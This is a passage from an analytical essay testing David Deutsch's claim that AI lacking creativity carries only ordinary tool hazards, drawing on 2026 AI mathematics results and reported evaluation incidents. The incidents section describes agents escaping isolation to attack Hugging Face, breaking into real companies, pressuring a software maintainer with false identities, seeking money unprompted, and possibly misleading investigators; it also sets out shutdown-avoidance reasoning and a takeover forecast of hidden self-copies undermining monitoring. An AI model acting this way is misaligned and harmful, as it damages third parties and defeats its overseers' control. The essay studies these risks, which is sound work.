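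By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without a Lean check would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, thought the release marked the start of a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes proof.

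The release includes manuscripts on famous problems. One contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Another contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. When the manuscripts appeared, mathematicians had not confirmed either proof, and an advisory group that OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

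For step 2, the most interesting question is who thought of the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had come up with them. They suggested that the model sets its own problems. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this and has not published the prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the model has already begun to do something that many sceptics say machines can't yet do. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would show whether the model can tell promising questions from hopeless ones.

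### Learning without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability. It consists of small environments, like simple video games, that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI score was about half a per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the text available to the model at each step. These human-designed features therefore added about 37 percentage points. But a human player who could not remember earlier moves would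 also do badly, so the higher score still helps show what the whole system can do. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons between models and does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

This test resembles the learning in Deutsch's example of lighting a fire more closely than a mathematical proof does. A player has to guess the rules and correct wrong guesses without anyone marking them along the way. However, the designers chose the problem and already knew the rules, so whatever Astra learned was new only to Astra. The environments also respond immediately to every move, unlike most scientific problems.

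### Results in the laboratory

The evidence from natural science is thinner. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, people had found the problem and at least part of the answer. Claude may still have contributed an important idea, but identifying it would require a full record of what the researchers told Claude and when.

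In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers about AI. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The sample is small, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's attempt at their own question. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the agents failed at a stage where no program could check whether their work was good.

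AI companies do not claim to have automated that stage. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

### Is it only search with a reliable checker?

A sceptic can explain most of these results without crediting the machines with creativity. People pick problems with checkable answers, models try a huge number of ideas, and software throws out the bad ones. This explanation fits the record well, since models have done best in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, and badly in Kirgis's experiment, where somebody had to judge whether the work was worth doing. Checkable answers also help in training, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out.

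Some of the ideas were also less new than they looked. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, and attributed the success to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together. But Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Mathematicians combine old ideas too, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. Occasionally the method itself looks new. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro produced a solution to an Erdős problem, using what seems to be a completely new approach to problems of that kind.

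The word "search" is the problem with this explanation. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 50 symbols, so a checker would not help a program that guessed at random. Astra found its proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture in 20 hours for $363. Something in the model must have directed it towards good ideas, which is much of what Deutsch means by creativity.

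Critical rationalists cannot dismiss a result merely because it came from guesses and a checker, since Popper thought people also make progress that way. Physicists also rely on experiment, a checker they did not build. The objection has to be that the machine cannot criticise the checker or the problem, and Epoch's test did not require Astra to do either.

The sceptic's strongest case is therefore about choosing problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that discovering the crucial lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving them. But Litt's point also supports the opposite view, because nobody gave Astra any lemmas. Wherever its Erdős proofs needed them, it had to come up with them itself, and so it chose smaller problems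 to solve on the way to the large one that people had chosen.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, describes another way the choice of problem matters. After OpenAI announced which problems Astra had solved, people gave one of them to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable in an ordinary chat, and both models solved it. Apparently they could have solved it earlier, but nobody had asked them to. This makes good questions look very valuable. But if attempts are cheap, a company doesn't need much taste in choosing problems, because it can try thousands of them, as OpenAI did in the autumn. That works only for problems that a person or a model has already written down.

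### Is the line moving?

People who expect AI to keep improving think sceptics are again raising the standard it must meet. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55 per cent on a test of school arithmetic on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60. Until recently, many people expected mathematics to be among the last fields that AI would transform. Now that models are solving research problems, sceptics say that the important part was choosing the problems.

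That description is fair to some sceptics but only partly fair to Deutsch. Popper's account of knowledge has always started with a problem, and Deutsch had already made the freedom to choose one's own aims the mark of an AGI in his 2019 essay. A follower who asks who chose the problem is therefore applying an old standard, but one who decides only now that mathematical proofs were never explanations would be changing the standard. Deutsch extends his test for good explanations to art and morality, so excluding mathematics would be odd.

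The trend in mathematics is also a poor guide to other fields. AI has progressed very fast in mathematics, but results there can be checked cheaply and reliably, while in most of science a test takes months or costs a great deal. Anyone who expects the same pace in biology or physics has to explain how models will learn without such checks. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that models can learn quickly without being told the rules, though the environment still responds clearly to each move.

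### Which claims have failed

Astra's result on the Erdős–Sós conjecture contradicts the claim in Popular Science that language models cannot write about breakthroughs that have yet to happen. No proof of the conjecture existed when Epoch gave it to Astra, and a program independent of the model verified the result. The broader complaint that models only recombine what people have written is much weaker than it was, because it is either false or true in a sense that also applies to much of human mathematics.

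Velthoven and Marcus wrote in 2024 that people are the only known source of new explanations. That was reasonable at the time, but it is hard to maintain now because Astra's line-up argument is new, shows why the threshold is where it is, and has details that are hard to change. A defender could reply that the proof explains a fact about networks and nothing about the physical world, but that would support only a narrower claim than the one Velthoven and Marcus made.

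Deutsch's argument that nobody can find a creative program by testing outputs has failed for mathematics too. Epoch specified what would count as a solution to 68 problems without knowing how to solve any of them. The argument still has some force for Deutsch's own example, dark matter, because no program can check whether a theory of dark matter is a good explanation.

If the line-up proof counts as new explanatory knowledge, step 2 is false as it stands. OpenAI trained Astra by present methods and without a theory of creativity, so both parts of the step would be false. The results do not count against a weaker version of step 2, which says that present methods will not produce a universal explainer. Astra might be able to create explanations in mathematics and very little else. Deutsch would say that creativity cannot be limited to one field in this way, but then he has to deny that the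 proof shows any creativity.

Several other sceptical claims have not been refuted. No AI system has yet proposed a new explanation of something in nature that then passed an experimental test. Zahavy's claim that language models cannot supply starting points like Einstein's therefore has no known counterexample, and no system has met the conditions that Deutsch accepted from Altman. Nobody has shown publicly that a model chose an important research problem by itself, although the doubts about OpenAI's manuscripts mean that this may already have happened. In the published results, no system rejected its assigned goal in favour of a better one it had found.

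## Whether a system without creativity can be dangerous as an agent

Even if models can now create explanations in mathematics, nobody has shown publicly that one has chosen its own goals. So step 3 could still be true. It is the claim that a system without creativity has no goals of its own and therefore poses only the ordinary hazards of a tool. Deutsch supports it with a claim about how creativity affects obedience and a prediction about what happens when a single-minded system meets people who can think freely.

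### Creativity against obedience

Deutsch argues in his 2019 essay that nobody could know in advance which ideas an AGI in his sense would never contemplate, because it could change its aims. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some people are. A chess program cannot turn to crime, because its designers removed the ability to consider anything except winning. Nobody can oppress such a system either. He writes that giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may be weird but does Siri no harm.

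Step 3 extends this from chess programs and Siri to all present AI. If a tool hurts somebody, either the design or the user was at fault, and engineers and courts have long experience of both. In the dialogue Walker hosted, Pinker compared AI safety to making bicycle tyres, arguing that no manufacturer has one team to make the tyre hold air and another to keep it on the rim, because a tyre that comes off is a bad tyre. Deutsch had just said much the same about AI as distinct from AGI, and he totally agreed.

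Deutsch also responds to the fear of a powerful machine with one fixed idea. He argues that forcing a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the long stasis of human prehistory, which he blames on cultures that trained children to conform. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the planet into paper clips because someone told it to make them. Deutsch replies that our ancestors' warped creativity led to stasis and delayed "the transformation of anything into anything". By this reasoning, an attacker that cannot question its aim should lose to an open society, whose members can think of things the attacker cannot.

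Stories about AI disasters often rely on a machine that is excellent at everything except recognizing that its goal is foolish. If finding new ways to reach a goal takes the same ability as questioning the goal, nobody could build such a machine.

But Deutsch's evidence from prehistory also counts against him. He writes that by adulthood prehistoric people "had in effect been reduced to AIs", with exquisite skills for enacting their culture and forcing it on their children. They were also the top predators of their time, and he describes their oppression as relentless and finely tuned. So, on his account, people who could not reconsider their aims did great harm for a very long time. The comparison with machines is loose, because these people had used creativity to learn their culture, but that weakens Deutsch's reassurance as much as it weakens this objection.

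### Whether goals depend on intelligence

Pinker doubted that creativity and obedience conflict. He relied on Hume's distinction between what people want and how well they reason about getting it. A machine, he said, would want autonomy only if somebody had programmed it to, so it could keep producing new melodies or cures without ever wanting to get up and walk around. Slaveholders used to claim that their slaves were happy and had no particular desire for autonomy, but Pinker said this was false of human beings.

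Deutsch replied that he would not call such a machine general. He had already given uranium as an example of an unforeseeable solution, and he added that winning the Second World War had taken pure mathematics and skill at crosswords. He argued that a creative system's goals can change because it faces choices between options such as steam and solar power.

But steam and solar power are both means. A system could switch from one to the other and still aim at cheap electricity, much as Astra chose which smaller results to prove on the way to a theorem that people had set. Deutsch needs a case in which the goal itself has to change, and such cases are easy to find. An inventor in 1900 trying to make as much electricity as possible would have met smoke, mining deaths and rising costs, and might sensibly have decided that people wanted something other than the maximum. A system that could not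 reconsider its goal would have kept maximising. Deutsch is right that this would make it a poor thinker, but the people he is arguing with worry about exactly this behaviour.

He told Pinker that a machine with fixed limits would run into a brick wall "eventually". His argument leaves open how much the machine could do before then.

Pinker's view that ability does not bring a desire for freedom also implies that it does not bring decency, so a very capable system could serve a terrible goal as readily as a good one. Pinker is not worried about this, for reasons that have little to do with creativity. He argues that building sophisticated systems takes many people, who work under the ordinary constraints of companies and other institutions. He finds it preposterous that an AI told to eliminate cancer would do so by exterminating humanity. He expects the real safety problems to become apparent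 as people build particular systems and see what harm they do.

### A fixed objective, competence and access

On the rival account, a dangerous system needs only an objective, enough competence to pursue it, and access to the things it could damage. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the main argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. Many objectives are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no interruptions, so a competent system may seek these things even though nobody gave it that goal. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch the coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

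Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has an 80 per cent chance of finishing its task if nobody interrupts it, and a 25 per cent chance of being interrupted. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. It could prevent the interruption, but the effort would reduce its chance of finishing to 75 per cent. That is still higher than 60, so a procedure that always picks the action most likely to succeed will prevent the interruption, even though survival is not part of its objective. If the risk of interruption were below about 6 per cent, the same procedure would not try to prevent it. The incentive therefore varies with circumstances, and the argument does not imply that every machine will resist being switched off.

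How dangerous a system is depends partly on what actions it can take. Chess programs have a completely fixed objective and play far better than any person, yet none has tried to get a faster computer, because they can only make legal chess moves. An agent built on a language model can run code, send messages and open accounts, so the safety record of chess programs is weak evidence about the safety of such agents.

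The account has a weakness too, because it assumes a system that always picks whatever best serves its objective. A trained network contains no line of code that states an objective. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards, and the resulting habits may fall well short of single-minded pursuit of a goal. Only evidence can show how strong the tendency is.

Deutsch's example of a wolf, which copes with unfamiliar forest without creativity, fits well with the rival account, in which the danger an agent poses depends on how its abilities compare with ours. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the wolf also catches its rabbit in a way that has never happened before, and may abandon the chase if it meets a possible mate. So he accepts that an uncreative system can pursue a living thing, adapt to new surroundings and switch between goals. Wolves seldom threaten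 people because people can outthink them, whether or not the wolf's goals are its own.

Patel also asked whether a program trained on financial history solely to make a trillion dollars on the stock market would count as powerful. Deutsch answered that any fortune would come from the programmer's idea about where to look for profitable trades. He allowed that a machine might capture some value, but said that most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want smartphones. He thinks no AI short of an AGI could have had that idea.

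A lack of creativity may be a good reason to doubt that a program would make a trillion dollars honestly. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the program could do harm, because a thief can steal a smartphone without being able to invent one. Patel mentioned a related argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, that destroying things is far easier than building them.

### The example of a pathogen

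The smallpox virus has fewer than 200,000 letters of genetic code, which contain no explanations, yet it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Other pathogens even overcome new defences without understanding them. When doctors use an antibiotic widely, the few bacteria that happen to survive it multiply, and eventually the drug stops working.

Smallpox shows that harm on an enormous scale does not require the ability to explain, but it is not an example of agentic risk, because a virus doesn't make plans or switch to another method when one fails. The case partly supports Deutsch, since creative people came to understand the disease and eradicated it, while the virus never evolved resistance to vaccination. But 184 years passed between Jenner's first vaccination and the World Health Organization's declaration in 1980 that the disease was gone, and smallpox killed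 hundreds of millions of people in that time.

Deutsch takes pathogens seriously enough to accept, with qualifications, a moratorium on making viruses more dangerous. But he told Patel that he was suspicious of making every laboratory stop, and pointed out that the most likely leak is an infected worker walking out of the front door.

Deutsch goes further in the 2019 essay, where he says that all existential dangers from the growth of knowledge come from weapons, including any weapon of mass destruction, in the hands of the enemies of civilisation. Such weapons have no creativity, so he must locate the danger in the people who use them. This account fits a bomb, which does nothing until somebody sets it off, better than an engineered virus, which keeps spreading after its makers lose control of it or change their minds. An AI agent that keeps working without supervision is more like the virus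 in this respect, but it can also change its methods.

### How "not an AGI" comes to mean "not dangerous"

Deutsch argues that an AGI could be as dangerous as a human being, but this does not imply that anything else is less dangerous. Even if present AI is not an AGI in Deutsch's sense, it follows that it is not dangerous as an agent only if nothing but a universal explainer can pursue something in a dangerous way. A wolf is a small-scale counterexample to that premise, because it can hunt and kill a person without being a universal explainer.

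The premise is easy to miss because "ends of its own" can mean two things. It can mean ends that a system has chosen and could reconsider, which present AI probably lacks. It can also mean whatever the system's behaviour is directed towards at the time, wanted or not. Step 3 is plausible if it means that AI has not chosen its ends, but the conclusion about ordinary hazards depends on the system's behaviour never being directed towards anything its operators would object to.

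The word "obedient" is also ambiguous. Deutsch's Totally Obedient Moron obeys in the sense that the processor carries out every instruction in the program, but users care whether the system does what they asked. A language model can ignore a plain request in English even while the processor carries out every instruction, because nobody wrote the rules that the finished model follows.

People are comfortable with tools mainly because they know roughly what a tool can do. The designer of a chess program can be certain that it will never consider fraud, but nobody who trains a language model can list the ideas it will never produce. Deutsch treated the absence of such a list as a mark of an AGI, but he also conceded in passing that an AI's choices, like an AGI's, can be hard to predict without running it. A language model may therefore lack creativity and also lack the known limits that make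 people comfortable with tools.

Deutsch has never claimed that AI is harmless, and he wants safety standards for driverless cars. The fairest version of step 3 is therefore that normal engineering will solve whatever dangers AI poses. Three disclosures in the summer of 2026 bear on that claim.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark, in which an agent had to obtain a hidden piece of text by one specified route. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises could not be solved that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents did this and that 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI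 models and data.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents could soon produce the hidden text without doing the exercises. In their written reasoning, the agents mistakenly assumed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway, although the report also mentions an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

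OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow set of questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

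The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller case in its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

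AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. Mistakes in the set-up also made some tasks look impossible. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the correct instructions. AISI is still unsure how far the agents mistook the people they dealt with for part of a fictional exercise.

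After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being prompted.

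The Mythos 5 case also contains a small example of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The model needed an account on a public service to complete its exercise. In trying to open one, it made several failed attempts to get money, although nobody had given it the goal of getting money.

### Negligence or warning

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, blames OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that it was a failure of the test environment and that it called to mind incompetence and negligence. In his view, the attack came from one program that OpenAI ran many times in parallel, not from a thousand hackers joining forces. He objects to any language that attributes intentions or independent goals to such systems, and he puts extinction by AI in the same category as a hostile alien landing. But he thinks these products can do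 a lot of damage and need proper controls.

Kaplan is right that people made serious mistakes, but the agents could still have been dangerous themselves, just as a tiger is dangerous even when a negligent zookeeper left its cage open. An ordinary program in the same badly built test would have stopped with an error message when its exercise proved impossible. Kaplan also says it is completely false that the agents broke out. Anthropic, however, says that its own models used a connection somebody had left open, while OpenAI's had to defeat the isolation around them.

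The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a similar position. He thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that many key innovations are still missing. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the present companies. He therefore accepts something close to step 2 but still thinks the harm is serious enough for outsiders to intervene.

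The security expert Bruce Schneier blames the wording of the instructions. After reading the prompt that AISI had published, he concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes, like a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. His explanation fits AISI's case but not OpenAI's, in which the instructions named the one permitted route and the agents worked hard to get around them.

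Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, was much more alarmed. Writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Those copies might then recruit later models, weaken the company's monitoring and take over more of its work, until governments depended on systems that nobody controlled.

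Cotra has read far more of the evidence than Kaplan, Newport or Schneier, and her description of the attack is a good reason to take it seriously. But she forecasts several further steps, none of which had happened in the period she studied. She says herself that the agents made little effort to hide from people. "More than 50% of the way" is also hard to assess without knowing how difficult the remaining steps are.

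### What the agents were pursuing

All three disclosures describe agents that used unauthorised means to pursue an objective people had set. AISI says its agents did this to complete the task. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it was judging its own product. None of the incidents came close to threatening humanity.

In the nearest thing to an exception, some of OpenAI's agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, so that other agents could learn something about the scorer. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed objective of passing one's own test, so it is a problem for the simplest version of the rival account as well as for step 3. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain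 cases. If so, they had learned a general habit of helping and applied it in a way OpenAI did not want, which is still far from choosing a goal after considering the alternatives.

In these incidents, agents directed sustained effort at real people and companies without anyone's permission. That is agentic risk on a small scale, though it is no evidence that present AI has ends of its own in Deutsch's sense. According to step 3, a system without creativity does not carry this kind of risk. Defenders of this step must either accept that these agents are creative, which contradicts step 2, or argue that the risk will always stay small.

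### Scale, speed and defence

To argue that the risk will stay small, a defender of step 3 would first have to account for how many agents companies run. Only six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. A person with that record would seem very trustworthy, but companies run enormous numbers of agents. Suppose a careful defender stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and 1,200 agents make one attempt each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. The chance is lower if the agents are copies of one program, as in Kaplan's point about one program running many times, because copies share the same weaknesses and tend to fail together. But copies that exchange messages can also share a success, as hundreds did in July.

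An agent's speed matters because creative people need time to think. Deutsch and Pinker agreed that a runaway AI was implausible because new knowledge depends on experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. This argument is good for designing drugs or computer chips, but much weaker for attacks on computer systems, where an agent can try something and see the result in seconds. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. Anthropic found its earliest case about three months after it happened.

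Deutsch's expectation that creative defenders will win also depends on their noticing the attack. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Mythos 5 published software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, until an automatic check, not a person, removed it. Defenders may also have worse tools than the attacker. Kaplan told Mounk that safety controls blocked Hugging Face from using OpenAI's software to work out what had happened, while the agents in the test had run with such controls off.

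The best example on Deutsch's side is the maintainer who rejected the malicious code. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented people to argue its case, but a suspicious human still noticed that something was wrong. AISI nevertheless warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

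## Whether a missing breakthrough makes precaution premature

If steps 1 to 3 are true after all, AGI in Deutsch's sense needs a breakthrough nobody has made, and until then AI carries only the ordinary hazards of a tool. According to step 4, preparing for the breakthrough is pointless because nobody knows what machines built on it will be like. A person can accept, as Deutsch does, that such machines might be very dangerous and still conclude that nothing can be done about them yet.

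### Starship safety

In the dialogue Walker hosted, Deutsch said that talking about AGI safety researchers now is a bit like talking about starship safety researchers, because nobody knows what technology starships will use, what its drawbacks will be or what could go wrong with it. He added that his disagreement with Pinker about AGI was purely theoretical for now and had no consequences for hiring safety researchers.

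The comparison to making airliners safe in 1800 works well for details. Nobody then could have written a useful rule about metal fatigue, which engineers began to study only decades later.

The argument is weaker for risks that follow from what people already know. To reach even the nearest star within a human lifetime, a starship would have to travel at about a tenth of the speed of light. Whatever engine it used, each kilogram would then carry as much energy as about 100,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly seven times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so a safety researcher could already warn against aiming a starship at an inhabited planet.

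People can put off starship safety because they know starships are far off, even though they don't know how starships will work. Building one would take vast amounts of energy and hardware, and outsiders would notice the construction. On Deutsch's account, AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, and he once wrote that it might arrive next week or in a century. Nobody knows even roughly how far away AGI is.

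Deutsch himself predicts that AGIs will have feelings, make mistakes, resent slavery and need money for the computers they run on. He told Pinker that when people are on the brink of discovering AGI, it will be "imperative to tweak our laws", including the laws on education, so that AGIs do not become enemies of civilisation. If these predictions are sound, people can learn something useful about AGI safety before the breakthrough. Anyone who plans to wait until then to change the law must also be able to tell when the breakthrough is near, but Deutsch's theory implies that there will be no sign of it.

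The usual alternative to preparing is to learn from accidents. Deutsch reminded Pinker that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the day of its first public demonstration. He presumably meant William Huskisson, who died at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, though earlier locomotives had already run in public. Engineers later made railways much safer. Popper's theory of knowledge encourages this approach, but it works only if somebody is left to correct the error. Deutsch conceded to Naval, in a discussion of how to bring up children, that disasters are very difficult to come back from. So critical rationalists have their own reason to take special care to avoid errors that nobody could correct.

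### What Popper's argument forbids

Step 4 gets better support from Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against historicism, his name for the view, held by Marx, that history follows laws that let us predict where it is going. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument from Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).

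The first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, which is hard to deny after the invention of nuclear weapons. The second is that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. It follows that nobody can predict the future course of history, that no scientific theory can support such predictions, and that historicists are attempting the impossible.

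The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper's short defence of it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anybody who could have stated general relativity in 1900 would have discovered it then. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He offered a longer proof, in a book published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the argument also reflects his belief that the universe is not deterministic. Deutsch doesn't need that belief. He allows that an AGI might be a deterministic program, but holds that without running it, nobody could prove what it won't eventually think.

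Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim that we lack future knowledge is trivially true, because he defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't yet have. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection barely weakens step 4, because anyone who has granted step 2 already accepts that an important idea is missing.

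More importantly, people can know something about a discovery they are unable to make. The same article mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Popper himself allowed conditional predictions, that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. "If somebody builds an AGI that is cheap to copy, there will soon be many of them" is one such prediction. Deutsch told Pinker that it is reasonable to talk about what will happen if somebody makes a computer that does so-and-so.

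Popper's argument also applies to dates. The arrival of AGI depends on future knowledge, so nobody can predict by scientific methods whether it will come within five years. Deutsch told Ferriss in *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, a 2023 podcast interview, that he didn't think we were anywhere near AGI, though he would love to be wrong. A critical rationalist is free to make such a guess. But anyone who calls precaution premature is relying on a prediction that AGI won't come soon, and by Popper's argument that prediction has no scientific support.

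### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, addressed the British Association in September 1933. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reports that he said experiments had shown the hope of releasing energy by splitting atoms to be moonshine. A fuller version of his words limits the claim to the means and knowledge available at the time, and in that form it was true.

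According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of a way to do it, though the exact date is in dispute. In his recollections, *England 1933*, Szilard says the idea of a nuclear chain reaction occurred to him as he walked through London pondering Rutherford's remark. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, those two could hit two more atoms and release four. Ten rounds of doubling would give about a thousand neutrons, and eighty rounds about a million billion billion. The first working reactor ran nine years later, on 2 December 1942.

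But physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard in 1934. He didn't know which element would work. His patent application described paired reactions in carbon and beryllium, and relied on a two-neutron particle that nobody had observed. The design would not have produced a practical reactor, let alone a bomb. A passage he dropped from the application mentioned uranium and thorium, but only as examples of elements that might be unstable enough. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei that the reactor depended on, until the end of 1938.

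The case partly supports Deutsch. A safety committee set up in 1934 might well have written rules about beryllium. But Szilard's general preparations remained useful after the discovery of fission, though most of his specific ones did not. He had asked for his patent to be kept secret, and when scientists announced the discovery in early 1939, he already understood what a chain reaction would mean. He had also read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which described atomic bombs before the First World War. Wells had foreseen some of the consequences of a discovery without knowing how anyone would make it.

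One case can't show how often experts are wrong, and people seldom retell the stories of sceptics who were right. Deutsch pointed out to Ferriss that Turing expected that by 2000 nobody would dispute that computers can think. Great scientists have therefore been both too sceptical and too optimistic about the future, as one would expect from Popper's argument.

### Waiting for a warning

Someone who holds this view might reply that people can start preparing when they see a sign. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a sign everybody accepts may never come. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded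 only 10 per cent. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky thinks each student looked to the others to see whether there was an emergency, while they all tried to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has been warned, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks that people who want to start work on AGI safety later are waiting for an alarm that doesn't exist. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute where he works, quotes his conclusion that people who won't act without an alarm will, even in the best case, not act "until it's too late to help much".

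He also borrows an example from Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, nobody would say it was too early to think about it. Anyone who had worked out that waiting was best would have a schedule of what to start and when. Deutsch would reject the comparison because there is no similar evidence that AGI is on its way.

A reader's comment on the essay offers a closer analogy. Somebody rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty rolls. The chance of a 1 within the next ten rolls is about 40 per cent, however long the game has lasted. A breakthrough that comes all at once, as Deutsch expects, might follow the same pattern, but nobody knows how likely it is in any given period.

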